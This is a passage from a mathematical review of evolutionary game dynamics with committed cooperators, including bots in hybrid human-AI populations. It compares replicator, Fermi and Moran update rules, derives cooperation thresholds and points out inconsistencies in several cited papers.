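| 0.05 | 7% | 63% | 11% (tipping point at 29%) |
| 0.1 | 19% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.245 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the committed agents later leave, full cooperation remains stable in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove, however, a few defectors are then enough to bring back the outcome that the ordinary replicator equation predicts.

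Nakajima and Masuda's general formulas give the same thresholds, 0.245 and 0.057. Nakajima and Masuda also analyze a game in which two players earn 1 each for choosing the same strategy and nothing otherwise. At w = 1, committed agents remove the tipping point in that game once z exceeds 0.207. The threshold in Model A is z = 1, so even when payoffs fully determine fitness, copying reduces the number of committed agents required by almost four fifths.

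### Where Cardillo and Masuda's figures don't fit

Cardillo and Masuda write that under replicator dynamics there is a critical mass at z = 0.3 in all three games, whether selection is strong or weak. Their equation gives lower thresholds, which vary with both the game and the selection intensity.

| w | Prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.026 |
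| 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.057 |

A value of 0.3 is enough for full cooperation at all three plotted selection intensities, but the threshold is lower in each case.

A table in their appendix contradicts their main text. For w = 0.49, it lists thresholds of 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.06 for the stag hunt and "N/A" for hawk-dove. Only the stag hunt figure agrees with their equation, which gives 0.057 before rounding.

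The other two entries result from defining the threshold as the value of z above which the quadratic equation for the mixed rest points has no real solution. This definition works in the stag hunt, where the two solutions merge and disappear. In hawk-dove the equation always has a real solution, so the entry is "N/A". But from z = 0.245 upward that solution is at or above x = 1, so it no longer describes a mixed population.

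In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the x² term vanishes and the equation is linear. Its only solution passes x = 1 at z = 0.245 and goes to infinity as z approaches 0.5, the value in the table. The condition z > w(T − 1) also gives 0.5 at w = 1, but this w is outside the allowed range. At w = 0.49, the table's entries for the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove should both be 0.245.

In their equations for infinite populations, the number of committed agents is measured per ordinary agent, as z is here, but in their simulations it is measured as a share of the whole population. A threshold of z = 0.245 corresponds to just under 20% of the population.

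### When small minorities have outsized influence

Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, study a version of Model B in which a player earns α for matching its opponent's strategy and 1 − α for differing. At α = 0.4, differing earns 1.5 times as much as matching, and they find that committed agents must exceed a third of the whole population. This share corresponds to z = 1/2, the threshold that the condition z > w(T − 1) gives for T = 3/2 and w = 1. They too find a smooth approach to full agreement in games where the two strategies would otherwise coexist. If both strategies have committed agents, full agreement is impossible because ordinary agents can always copy either side.

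All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a group's influence is proportional to its size, so agents encounter a strategy used by 1% of the population 1% of the time. Kitching and colleagues instead raise each strategy's share of the population to a power q. The psychologist Bibb Latané estimated exponents of 0.24 and 0.46 in experiments on social influence, while researchers studying how languages compete found 1.31.

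With q = 1/2, a group making up 1% of the population has as much influence as a 10% group would under the usual assumption. A few defectors among cooperators then attract so many copiers that full cooperation is unstable, however many agents are committed to it. In the same model without payoffs, if q = 1/2 and half the population is committed to one option, about 15% of the population still holds the other in the long run. With q above 1, very small groups have almost no influence, and any number of committed cooperators makes full cooperation stable against a few defectors.

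## What does the Fermi rule predict when some agents always cooperate?

Cardillo and Masuda combine the Fermi rule with Model B, in which ordinary agents play against committed cooperators and also copy them. Their equation again subtracts the rate at which ordinary agents give up cooperation from the rate at which they take it up.

### The equation

Suppose that an ordinary agent reconsiders its strategy. It is a defector with probability 1 − x. Out of every 1 + z agents, x + z cooperate, so it looks at a cooperator with probability (x + z)/(1 + z), and it copies that cooperator with probability p₊ = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). In the other direction, the agent is a cooperator with probability x, looks at a defector with probability (1 − x)/(1 + z), and copies it with probability p₋ = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Since p₊ is exp(βΔ) times p₋, subtracting gives

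dx/dt = (1 − x)[(x + z)exp(βΔ) − x] / [(1 + z)(1 + exp(βΔ))].

The denominator is always positive and affects only the speed. At z = 0, the equation reduces to the tanh equation.

At x = 0 the square bracket equals z exp(βΔ), so full defection is no longer a rest point once z is above zero, as in the replicator version of Model B. However, the flow away from it can be very small. In the running prisoner's dilemma with β = 10 and one committed cooperator for every ten ordinary agents, about 6 in 10,000 ordinary agents start cooperating per unit of time.

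Full cooperation, x = 1, remains a rest point. Any other rest point must satisfy

(x + z)/x = exp(−βΔ).

The left side measures how much committed agents increase the number of cooperators available to copy. The right side measures how much more likely a cooperator is to copy a defector than a defector is to copy a cooperator. The left side is greater than 1, so Δ must be negative, which means that ordinary cooperators earn less than defectors at a mixed rest point. Committed agents offset this disadvantage by giving defectors more cooperators to copy.

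A change of variables makes all three games easier to solve. Let X = (x + z)/(1 + z) be the share of cooperators in the whole population and F = z/(1 + z) the share of committed agents. Dividing the rest-point condition by 1 + z and rearranging gives

F = X[1 − exp(βΔ)].

The payoff gap depends only on X, so the right side is the committed share needed to hold total cooperation at X. Cooperation grows if F is larger than this share and shrinks if F is smaller.

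| Game | Few committed agents | Many committed agents | z at which the portrait changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | → ● ← ← ← ○ | → → → → ● | exp(β/2) − 1 |
| Hawk-dove | → → ● ← ← ○ | → → → → ● | exp(β/2) − 1 |
| Stag hunt | → ● ← ○ → → ● | → → → → ● | 0.059 at β = 1, 0.373 at β = 10 |

The next table gives the share of ordinary agents who cooperate in the long run, starting from universal defection.

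| z (committed share) | Prisoner's dilemma, β = 1 | β = 10 | Hawk-dove, β = 1 | β = 10 | Stag hunt, β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (5%) | 8% | 0.03% | 56% | 49% | 13% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (9%) | 15% | 0.07% | 62% | 47% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 (17%) | 31% | 0.1% | 70% | 44% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 (33%) | 77% | 0.3% | 91% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 (50%) | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

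### Prisoner's dilemma

The gap in the running game stays at −1/2 for every x and z, so the rest-point condition has a simple solution:

x* = z / (exp(β/2) − 1).

The number of ordinary agents who cooperate grows in proportion to the number of committed cooperators until everyone cooperates. Each committed cooperator sustains about 1.5 ordinary ones at β = 1, but at β = 10 it takes 147 committed cooperators to sustain one ordinary cooperator.

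Full cooperation therefore requires z, the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, to be at least exp(β/2) − 1. Committed agents must then make up at least 1 − exp(−β/2) of the whole population, which is 39% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 10. Raising β from 1 to 10 multiplies the required z by 227, whereas in Masuda's replicator model the outcome depends mainly on the ratio z/w.

The same calculation works for any payoffs. When everyone cooperates, the gap is 1 − T whatever z is, so full cooperation is stable if

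z > exp(β(T − 1)) − 1.

In the running games, full cooperation is also stable at exact equality. With one committed cooperator per ordinary agent, it is stable for T up to 1.69 at β = 1 but only up to 1.07 at β = 10.

Full cooperation is unstable in the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove, as Cardillo and Masuda describe, but only below this threshold, which is z = 0.65 at β = 1. They are right that the prisoner's dilemma in the running example has no sudden transition at any β, but other prisoner's dilemmas do. With T = 1.02, S = −0.1 and β = 10, full cooperation becomes stable once committed agents make up 18% of the population, but a population that starts from defection does not reach it until they make up 25%. Cooperation among the other agents then jumps from about 60% to 100%. In this game, defectors' payoff advantage shrinks as cooperation spreads, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

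### Hawk-dove

In the hawk-dove game, committed cooperators give ordinary agents more cooperators to copy, but they also raise the payoff from defecting, which is highest against a cooperator. Selection intensity determines which effect is stronger.

For small z, the stable share of cooperators among ordinary agents is close to

1/2 + z(2/β − 1/2).

Adding a few committed cooperators therefore raises cooperation among ordinary agents if β is below 4 and lowers it if β is above 4. This agrees with Cardillo and Masuda's phase portraits, in which the mixture moves towards full cooperation at β = 1 and towards defection at β = 10 and β = 100.

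When β is very large, copying is so sensitive to payoffs that the gap at the mixture must be almost zero. Ordinary cooperation then follows 1/2 − z/2, as in Model A.

At β = 10, cooperation among ordinary agents falls to a minimum of about 14%, when there are six or seven committed cooperators per ordinary agent, and then rises to 100% at z = 147. Total cooperation, which includes the committed agents, rises throughout. At z = 1, for example, 30% of ordinary agents and 65% of the whole population cooperate. Under Model A, the total would still be 50%.

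### Stag hunt

The gap in the running stag hunt is X − 1/2, so the committed share needed to hold total cooperation at X is

F = X[1 − exp(−β(1/2 − X))].

F is zero at X = 0, where there is no cooperation to sustain, and at X = 1/2, the original tipping point, where cooperation and defection have equal payoffs. Between these points, F rises to a peak and then falls. At β = 10, the peak is F = 27%, at X = 35%.

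If the actual committed share is below the top of the hump, two levels of total cooperation satisfy the condition. The lower one is stable because if cooperation rises a little above it, the committed share is too small to sustain the increase, and cooperation falls back. The higher one is a tipping point, above which the committed share is more than enough and cooperation keeps growing. At β = 10 and z = 0.2, the share of ordinary agents who cooperate is 0.8% at the stable state and 35% at the tipping point.

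As in the replicator version, adding committed agents brings the two states together until they merge, here at the top of the hump, and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Just below the threshold at β = 10, a population that starts from defection gets stuck at about 11% ordinary cooperators, but slightly more committed agents carry it to 100%. This is a critical mass effect, unlike the gradual rise in the prisoner's dilemma.

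Solving for the top of the hump gives these thresholds:

| β | z at the threshold | Committed share of the population | Cardillo and Masuda's value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 5.5% | about 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 27% | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 45% | none observed |

Their two approximate values are slightly high, perhaps because they read them off a few plotted curves. At β = 100 they report no critical mass effect, but their equation has one at a larger z.

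For small β, the top of the hump is at about F = β/16, so a tiny committed minority is enough under weak selection. As β grows without limit, the hump approaches the straight line F = X up to X = 1/2, and the committed share must reach the tipping point. Ordinary agents then never copy anyone with a lower payoff, so cooperation cannot spread until committed agents alone are numerous enough to give it the higher payoff.

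### Cardillo and Masuda's simulations

Cardillo and Masuda also simulated 10,000 agents at β = 10, averaging 50 runs for each share of committed cooperators from zero to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators had almost no effect on ordinary agents. In hawk-dove, they somewhat lowered cooperation among ordinary agents. In the stag hunt, ordinary agents went from almost no cooperation to full cooperation when the committed share reached about 0.15.

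The outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove fit the equation, but the jump in the stag hunt comes much earlier than the equation predicts. It comes when always-cooperators make up 0.15 of the whole population, which corresponds to z = 0.18, less than half the threshold of 0.373.

Part of the difference may come from how the simulated agents earn their payoffs. In the equation, agents compare exact average payoffs. In the simulation, each round consists of 50,000 games between randomly chosen pairs, so an agent plays ten games on average and adds up its payoffs. Some cooperators meet many other cooperators by chance and earn more than the defectors who compare payoffs with them. For the running stag hunt, including this luck lowers the predicted threshold from 27% to about 23% of the population, still well above 15%.

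The payoffs may account for the rest, since the threshold is very sensitive to S. With exact average payoffs, changing S from −0.5 to −0.3 lowers the threshold from 27% to 16%. Cardillo and Masuda describe the simulated games as "arbitrary choices of T and S". The only specific values they list, in an appendix on replicator dynamics, are those of the running games. The starting point also matters, since a population that begins with enough ordinary cooperators needs fewer committed ones.

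They also simulated 1,000 agents across the whole range of T and S. The sudden jump appeared everywhere in the stag hunt quarter, while the effect in hawk-dove was small and gradual everywhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the equation predicts, cooperation rose gradually for some payoffs and jumped for others, and at β = 10 it hardly changed unless T was close to 1.

### When the committed agents are bots

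In several recent models, the committed agents represent bots or AI systems and the ordinary agents represent humans. The mathematics is mostly the same, but some of these bots defect, discriminate or cooperate only part of the time.

In *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023), each bot cooperates with a fixed probability φ. If φ is strictly between 0 and 1, humans can always copy either strategy from a bot, so neither full cooperation nor full defection is a rest point. At β = 0, where payoffs don't affect imitation, human cooperation settles at φ.

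In their snowdrift game (T = 1.2, S = 0.5), 71% of humans cooperate without bots. According to their equation, adding 0.4 bots per human changes this as follows.

| | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots always cooperate | 100% | 61% |
| Bots always defect | 19% | 95% |

Under strong selection, humans do the opposite of what the bots do, because cooperating earns a higher payoff when more of the other agents defect. Under weak selection, they mostly copy what they see. Guo and colleagues found the same reversal with bots that cooperated 10% or 90% of the time, and simulations of 1,000 agents supported their numerical results.

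Guo and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.3 and S = −0.2. If there are as many bots as humans and the bots cooperate 90% of the time, the equation gives 82% human cooperation at β = 1 and 7% at β = 10. At β = 100, they found that neither the number of bots nor the bots' behaviour made a difference.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI in a prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b. Samaritan AI always cooperates, and humans may copy it. Discriminatory AI cooperates only with cooperators, and humans never copy it, so it works like Mobilia's facilitators.

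For 100 humans, with b = 2 and c = 1, their formulas give the number of AI agents needed for cooperation to be more common than defection in the long run, assuming that humans very rarely switch strategy at random.

| β | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 102 |
| 1 | 58 | 102 |
| 5 | about 5,500 | 102 |

At β = 0.1, the population cooperates 17% of the time with two Samaritans and 88% of the time with three. The number of discriminatory AI agents needed is the same at every β because enough of them give cooperators a higher payoff than defectors, and selection of any strength then favours cooperation. Samaritans never give cooperators the higher payoff. They only make it easier to find a cooperator to copy, which matters less as selection gets stronger.

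Booker and colleagues describe low β as a slow-moving society that resists change, which is a doubtful reading of the Fermi rule. At β = 0.1, humans who look at someone with the other strategy still copy it about half the time. They pay little attention to payoffs, but they don't change strategy any less often.

Two of their results for infinite populations conflict with their equation. Their general threshold for Samaritans simplifies to a share of 1 − exp(−βc), which matches the condition above and gives 63% for β = 1 and c = 1. The simplified formula they print gives 27%, and its value falls as selection gets stronger. Their conclusion that a large enough benefit b leads all humans to cooperate, even under strong selection, also conflicts with the equation, because b cancels out of the payoff gap, as it does without committed agents.

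The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), adds that cooperation increases if people can recognise AI agents and disregard how well they do. The preprint's equation shows how large this effect can be, because it has a separate selection intensity for copying AI. If that intensity is zero, a human defector who looks at a Samaritan copies it half the time, regardless of payoffs. Full cooperation is then stable once z exceeds 2 tanh(β(T − 1)/2), which is never more than 2. In the running prisoner's dilemma at β = 10, the threshold falls from 147 Samaritans per human to just under 2.

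If humans cannot copy the bots, the bots can affect cooperation only by changing the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors. In He, Shen and colleagues (2024), *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, the bots don't play the game but add the same amount to everyone's payoff, or subtract it, whatever their strategy. This leaves the gap unchanged, so a well-mixed population still ends in full defection however many bots there are.

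Humans may also copy a probability of cooperating instead of a single action. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, Si, He and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 agents in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 + r and S = −r. When humans could only cooperate or defect, bots lost most of their effect as r rose. When humans could copy any probability of cooperating, and half the population were bots that cooperated 90% of the time, cooperation dominated up to about r = 0.1 at β = 10.

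In all their versions, the bots stopped helping once β exceeded about 100. For outright cooperation and defection, the equation explains why. At r = 0.1 and β = 100, a cooperator who looks at a defector is about 22,000 times as likely to switch as a defector who looks at a cooperator, and even making half the population bots cannot offset that.

Strong selection is less of an obstacle to bots that punish. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) study the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. In their model, 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers copy others in the same role using the Fermi rule, and proposers offer either 50% or 10%.

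AI receivers that refuse low offers led to fair offers and strict receivers in both human groups, because each refusal makes low offers less profitable. One such receiver was enough at β = 0.1, and about 58 were enough at β = 100. AI proposers that always offered half had no effect at β = 100, because they pay lenient and strict receivers the same amount, so human receivers gain nothing by becoming strict.

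## Why do committed agents separate rules that otherwise agree?

When nobody is committed, agents switch in both directions, and only the difference between the two flows changes the share of cooperators. Two copying rules with the same difference therefore predict the same level of cooperation over time, even if agents switch far more often under one of them. Committed cooperators give defectors more cooperators to copy without giving cooperators more defectors to copy. The net flow then depends on the size of each copying probability, so rules that share a replicator equation can lead to different outcomes.

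### Same net flow, different outcomes

Two earlier rules show this in the running prisoner's dilemma. Under the linear rule of Traulsen et al., which starts from a baseline probability of one half, a defector copies a cooperator with probability 3/8 and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 5/8. If agents copy only those who earn more, as Fontanari proposes, but compare average payoffs, those probabilities are 0 and 1/4, respectively. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives −1/4 under both rules, so without committed agents both give dx/dt = −x(1 − x)/4.

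Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ordinary agents cooperate and that each reconsiders once. The table gives the expected number of switches without committed agents and with 250 committed cooperators.

| | Start cooperating | Stop cooperating | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, nobody committed | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Copying only better-off agents, nobody committed | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Linear rule, 250 committed cooperators | 108 | 80 | +28 |
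| Copying only better-off agents, 250 committed cooperators | 0 | 32 | −32 |

The committed cooperators raise the number of defectors who look at a cooperator from 160 to 288. Under the linear rule, three in eight of these defectors switch, which is enough to reverse the direction of change. If agents copy only those who earn more, no defectors switch, because cooperators earn less.

### The equation with committed agents on both sides

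*Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) gives the equation for any copying rule. Sandholm suggests that some people never reconsider a choice because it matters little to them or because they are busy with other things. His model allows both committed cooperators and committed defectors, so let γ₁ and γ₀ be their respective numbers per ordinary agent.

The flows follow as they did for the Fermi rule, except that an agent now looks at a cooperator with probability (x + γ₁)/(1 + γ₀ + γ₁) and at a defector with probability (1 − x + γ₀)/(1 + γ₀ + γ₁). Subtracting one flow from the other gives

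dx/dt = [x(1 − x)(p₊ − p₋) + (1 − x)γ₁p₊ − xγ₀p₋] / (1 + γ₀ + γ₁).

The first term in the square bracket is the mean dynamic without committed agents, which contains only the difference p₊ − p₋. The other two terms contain p₊ and p₋ separately. The p₊ term pushes the population away from full defection, and the p₋ term pushes it away from full cooperation.

Sandholm's paper has γ₀ + γ₁ in the denominator instead of 1 + γ₀ + γ₁. This must be a slip, because the population's speed would then grow without bound as the share of committed agents fell to zero. With one committed agent on each side per hundred ordinary agents, the population would move 51 times too fast. Sandholm's *Online Appendix to "Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents"* (2012) has the correct denominator. The slip changes only the speed, not the rest points.

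The equation applies when the number of committed agents grows in proportion to the population. If that number stays fixed at ten, for example, their share shrinks to zero as the population grows, and the ordinary mean dynamic applies again. The extra terms also disappear if ordinary agents never copy committed ones, as in Model A.

Si and colleagues simulated a case with committed agents on both sides. In the version of their model where humans either cooperate or defect, nine out of ten bots always cooperate and one in ten always defects. If half the population are bots, γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₀ = 0.1. Setting dx/dt to zero and rearranging gives

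p₊/p₋ = x(1 − x + γ₀) / [(1 − x)(x + γ₁)].

In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 0.1, cooperators always earn 0.1 less than defectors, so p₊/p₋ is exp(−0.1β). If agents compare average payoffs, 88% of humans cooperate at β = 1, 41% at β = 10 and 0.004% at β = 100.

### The copying odds

With committed cooperators only, γ₁ is z and γ₀ is zero. The square bracket becomes (1 − x)[(x + z)p₊ − xp₋], so full cooperation is a rest point, and any other rest point must satisfy

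x / (x + z) = p₊ / p₋.

The left side is the share of cooperators who are ordinary agents, and the right side is the copying odds. Cooperation grows when the odds are higher than this share and shrinks when they are lower. If the odds are 0.6, the population settles where 60% of cooperators are ordinary and 40% are committed, so 100 committed cooperators sustain 150 ordinary ones.

Without committed agents, the left side is 1 whenever anybody cooperates. The outcome then depends only on whether the odds are above or below 1, which is the same for every rule that favours higher payoffs. With committed cooperators, the left side is less than 1, so the outcome also depends on how far the odds are below 1, which can differ between rules.

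As x approaches 1, the left side approaches 1/(1 + z), the ordinary agents' share of the whole population. Full cooperation is therefore stable if the copying odds near it are higher than that share. With one committed cooperator for every ten ordinary agents, the odds must exceed about 91%.

### One prisoner's dilemma under nine models

The table below applies the condition to the running prisoner's dilemma with z = 0.1. It includes the two rules from earlier in which an agent considers only one payoff, under the names Sandholm uses in his appendix:

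- **Imitation of success:** an agent copies the other with probability 0.4 × (other's payoff + 1).
- **Imitation driven by dissatisfaction:** an agent copies the other with probability 0.4 × (2 − own payoff).

| Model | Equation with nobody committed | Copying odds at the rest point | Ordinary agents who cooperate, z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed agents never copied | that of the rule in use | not relevant | 0 |
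| Copying only better-off agents | replicator × 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear rule, baseline one half, w = 1 | replicator × 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Imitation of success | replicator × 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | replicator × 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Moran process, w = 0.1 | adjusted replicator | 0.95 | 1 |
| Moran process, w = 0.49 | adjusted replicator | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | replicator × 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
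| Fermi rule, β = 10 | replicator × 1.97 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

When nobody is committed, the Fermi rule is a constant multiple of the replicator equation because the payoff gap in this game is constant. The other copying rules in the table, except the Moran process, also match the replicator equation up to a constant factor. All the copying rules, including the Moran process, predict that cooperation dies out. With one committed cooperator for every ten ordinary agents, their predictions range from no cooperation among ordinary agents to full cooperation.

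When agents copy only better-off agents and compare average payoffs, no ordinary agents cooperate. Fontanari's original rule compares payoffs from single games instead, so a lucky cooperator can earn more than an unlucky defector, and about 2% of ordinary agents cooperate.

Imitation of success and imitation driven by dissatisfaction follow the same equation when nobody is committed, but with committed agents, which rule produces more cooperation depends on z. At z = 0.1, 29% of ordinary agents cooperate under the dissatisfaction rule and 18% under the success rule. At z = 0.25, 53% cooperate under the dissatisfaction rule and 100% under the success rule.

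Committed agents separate the rules because everyone's payoff rises as cooperation spreads. Under imitation of success, the half-point gap shrinks relative to the payoffs that agents respond to, so the copying odds rise from 0.5 when everyone defects to 0.8 when everyone cooperates. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, defectors become nearly content and seldom look for a better strategy, so the odds fall from 0.8 to 0.5 over the same range. Full cooperation therefore requires one committed cooperator per ordinary agent under dissatisfaction, four times as many as under success.

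### Copying agents who earn less

Solving the rest-point condition for x gives

x* = z p₊ / (p₋ − p₊).

The denominator is the net flow that the replicator equation describes. The numerator contains the probability that a defector copies a cooperator, who earns less in the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary cooperation therefore depends on how often agents copy someone who earns less than they do.

Suppose that agents copy better-off agents as before, and also copy anyone they look at with an added probability c, whatever the payoffs. Then p₊ = c and p₋ = c + 1/4. Since p₊ − p₋ = −1/4 for any c, the replicator equation stays the same, but x* = 4cz. With z = 0.1, ordinary cooperation ranges from 0 to 30% as c goes from 0 to its maximum of 3/4. The linear rule corresponds to c = 3/8.

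Fontanari's derivation of the replicator equation does not require agents to copy others who earn less. But when agents compare average payoffs, committed cooperators can sustain ordinary cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if agents sometimes copy lower earners. Sandholm assumes that every copying probability is above some positive minimum, so agents in his model can always copy a lower earner.

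### Why the thresholds are so far apart

The copying odds are exp(βΔ) under the Fermi rule and f_C/f_D in the Moran process. Near full cooperation, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns T, so the odds are

- exp(−β(T − 1)) under the Fermi rule,
- 1/(1 + w(T − 1)) in the Moran process.

Full cooperation is stable if these odds exceed 1/(1 + z). This condition gives the thresholds from the previous sections, z > exp(β(T − 1)) − 1 for the Fermi rule and z > w(T − 1) for the Moran process.

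The Fermi and Moran odds are nearly the same under weak selection, because exp(β(T − 1)) − 1 is close to β(T − 1) when β is small. They differ more as selection becomes stronger. The Fermi odds can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the Moran odds cannot fall below 1/T, because w is at most 1. With T = 3/2, this limit is two thirds, since a defector in a cooperative population has at most 1.5 times a cooperator's fitness and its strategy spreads at most 1.5 times as readily. Under the Fermi rule with β = 10 and the same T, a cooperator who looks at a defector is 148 times as likely to switch as a defector who looks at a cooperator.

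The thresholds also respond differently to the payoffs. Doubling the extra gain from defecting, T − 1, from 1/2 to 1 doubles the Moran threshold, from 0.245 to 0.49 at w = 0.49. Under the Fermi rule, the same change squares 1 + z, where z is the threshold. The threshold then rises from 0.65 to 1.72 at β = 1, and from 147 to about 22,000 at β = 10.

The odds in the Moran process also depend on how much everyone earns, as they do under imitation of success. In the running prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.49, they rise from 0.52 when everyone defects to 0.80 when everyone cooperates, while the Fermi rule's odds at β = 1 are always 0.61. As a result, five committed cooperators per hundred ordinary agents sustain slightly less cooperation in the Moran process than under the Fermi rule (7% against 8%), but twenty per hundred sustain about twice as much (63% against 31%).

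The condition also applies to games with a tipping point. In terms of X and F, the shares of cooperators and of committed agents in the whole population, it becomes

F = X(1 − copying odds).

Kitching and colleagues use a rule under which an agent copies another at a rate proportional to the other's payoff. The copying odds are therefore the ratio of the two average payoffs, as in a Moran process with w = 1. In the coordination version of their game, if matching pays 1 and differing pays nothing, the odds are X/(1 − X), and the tipping point disappears once the committed share F exceeds 17%. Nakajima and Masuda found the same threshold for this game, which they express as a ratio of committed to uncommitted agents, z = 0.207. Under the Fermi rule with β = 10, the committed share must reach 35% to remove the tipping point.

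### When the Moran process and the Fermi rule agree exactly

The difference between the two models comes from how the Moran process turns payoffs into fitness. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, compare processes based on fitness, such as the Moran process, with copying rules based on the payoff difference. They ask when the two give a single newcomer the same chance of taking over a finite population, in every game and at every selection intensity. If f is the function that turns a payoff into fitness and g is the copying probability for a given payoff difference, the condition is

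f(a)/f(b) = g(a − b)/g(b − a) for all payoffs a and b.

The copying odds in the fitness-based process, given by the ratio of the two fitnesses, must equal the odds under the copying rule. The odds under the copying rule depend only on the difference between the payoffs, so the fitness ratio must too. It doesn't if fitness is 1 plus payoff, because payoffs of 0 and 1 give a ratio of 1/2, while payoffs of 1 and 2 give 2/3. The ratio depends only on the difference if each additional point of payoff multiplies fitness by the same factor, which makes fitness exponential, f(π) = exp(βπ). If the probabilities of switching in the two directions also add up to 1, the copying rule must be the Fermi rule.

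Wu and colleagues did not include committed agents, but their result still holds with them because the rest points depend only on the copying odds and the numbers of committed agents. A Moran process with exponential fitness therefore has the same rest points as the Fermi rule with the same β, for any game and any z. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, with z = 0.1, both give 15% ordinary cooperators at β = 1 and 0.07% at β = 10. Nakajima and Masuda consider exponential fitness in an appendix, and their condition for cooperation to grow, −βΔ < ln((x + z)/x), is the same as for the Fermi rule.

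The rules still differ in speed. If everyone but the committed agents defects at first, 5.7% of ordinary agents start cooperating per unit of time in the exponential Moran process with β = 1 and z = 0.1, compared with 3.4% under the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues show that no fitness-based process can match a copying rule of this kind in every game on both speed and a newcomer's chance of taking over.

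Other copying rules also have the Fermi rule's odds. If agents ignore half their opportunities to reconsider and otherwise follow the Fermi rule, both copying probabilities halve and their ratio stays the same. An imitation rule can also have the odds of the ordinary Moran process, if an agent copies another with a probability equal to the other's fitness divided by the sum of their fitnesses. So only the effect of payoffs on the copying odds matters, not whether strategies spread by reproduction or by imitation.

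For weak selection, Wu and colleagues find a much looser condition. The slope of fitness at zero payoff, divided by fitness there, need only equal twice the corresponding ratio for the copying probability at equal payoffs. This doubled ratio is β for the Fermi rule and 1 for the linear rule with w = 1 and a largest payoff difference of 2. The linear rule and the Fermi rule with β = 1 therefore both lead to 15% cooperation in the table. The ratio is undefined for copying only better-off agents, because the probability of copying someone who earns the same is zero.

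### Why Masuda and Cardillo reached different conclusions

To test whether his results depended on the Moran process, Masuda repeated some of them with the Fermi rule and found them "qualitatively the same". Cardillo and Masuda later concluded that the effect of committed agents depends on the update rule. The two papers used different selection strengths under the Fermi rule.

Masuda used only β = 0.5, while Cardillo and Masuda used β = 1, 10 and 100. The table lists the thresholds for full cooperation at T = 3/2, from lowest to highest.

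| Model | Used by | Copying odds near full cooperation | Threshold z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, w = 0.1 | both papers | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Moran, w = 0.3 | Cardillo and Masuda | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Moran, w = 0.49 | Cardillo and Masuda | 0.80 | 0.245 |
| Fermi, β = 0.5 | Masuda | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Moran, w = 1 | Masuda | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | Cardillo and Masuda | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Fermi, β = 10 | Cardillo and Masuda | 0.007 | 147 |
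| Fermi, β = 100 | Cardillo and Masuda | 2 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10²¹ |

Masuda's threshold for the Fermi rule lies between his thresholds for the two settings of the Moran process, so his test of the Fermi rule was unlikely to give a very different result. The same is true at the other temptation he tested, T = 5/2, where the thresholds are 0.15 for the Moran process at w = 0.1, 1.1 for the Fermi rule and 1.5 for the Moran process at w = 1.

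In Cardillo and Masuda's comparison, even the weakest selection under the Fermi rule is stronger, by this measure, than the strongest selection in the Moran process. They call w = 0.49 the limit of strong selection, but it gives the same threshold as the Fermi rule at β = 0.44. Their z = 0.3 would also have been enough for full cooperation under the Fermi rule at Masuda's β = 0.5.

Even so, they could not have matched the Fermi rule at β = 10 by raising w. At w = 1, the Moran process has the same threshold as the Fermi rule at β = 0.81, and they had to keep w below 1/2. Exponential fitness is positive for any payoff, so it would have removed the limit on w. The Moran process at β = 10 would then also have needed 147 committed cooperators per ordinary agent for full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

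## How well do finite populations follow the infinite-population prediction?

In a finite population, chance pushes the share of cooperators up and down and can wipe out a strategy. The infinite-population model predicts the dynamics well when selection intensity times population size is large, although even then chance can determine the outcome over very long times.

### What chance adds

For the Fermi rule, Traulsen and colleagues add a random term to the tanh equation:

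dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) ξ,

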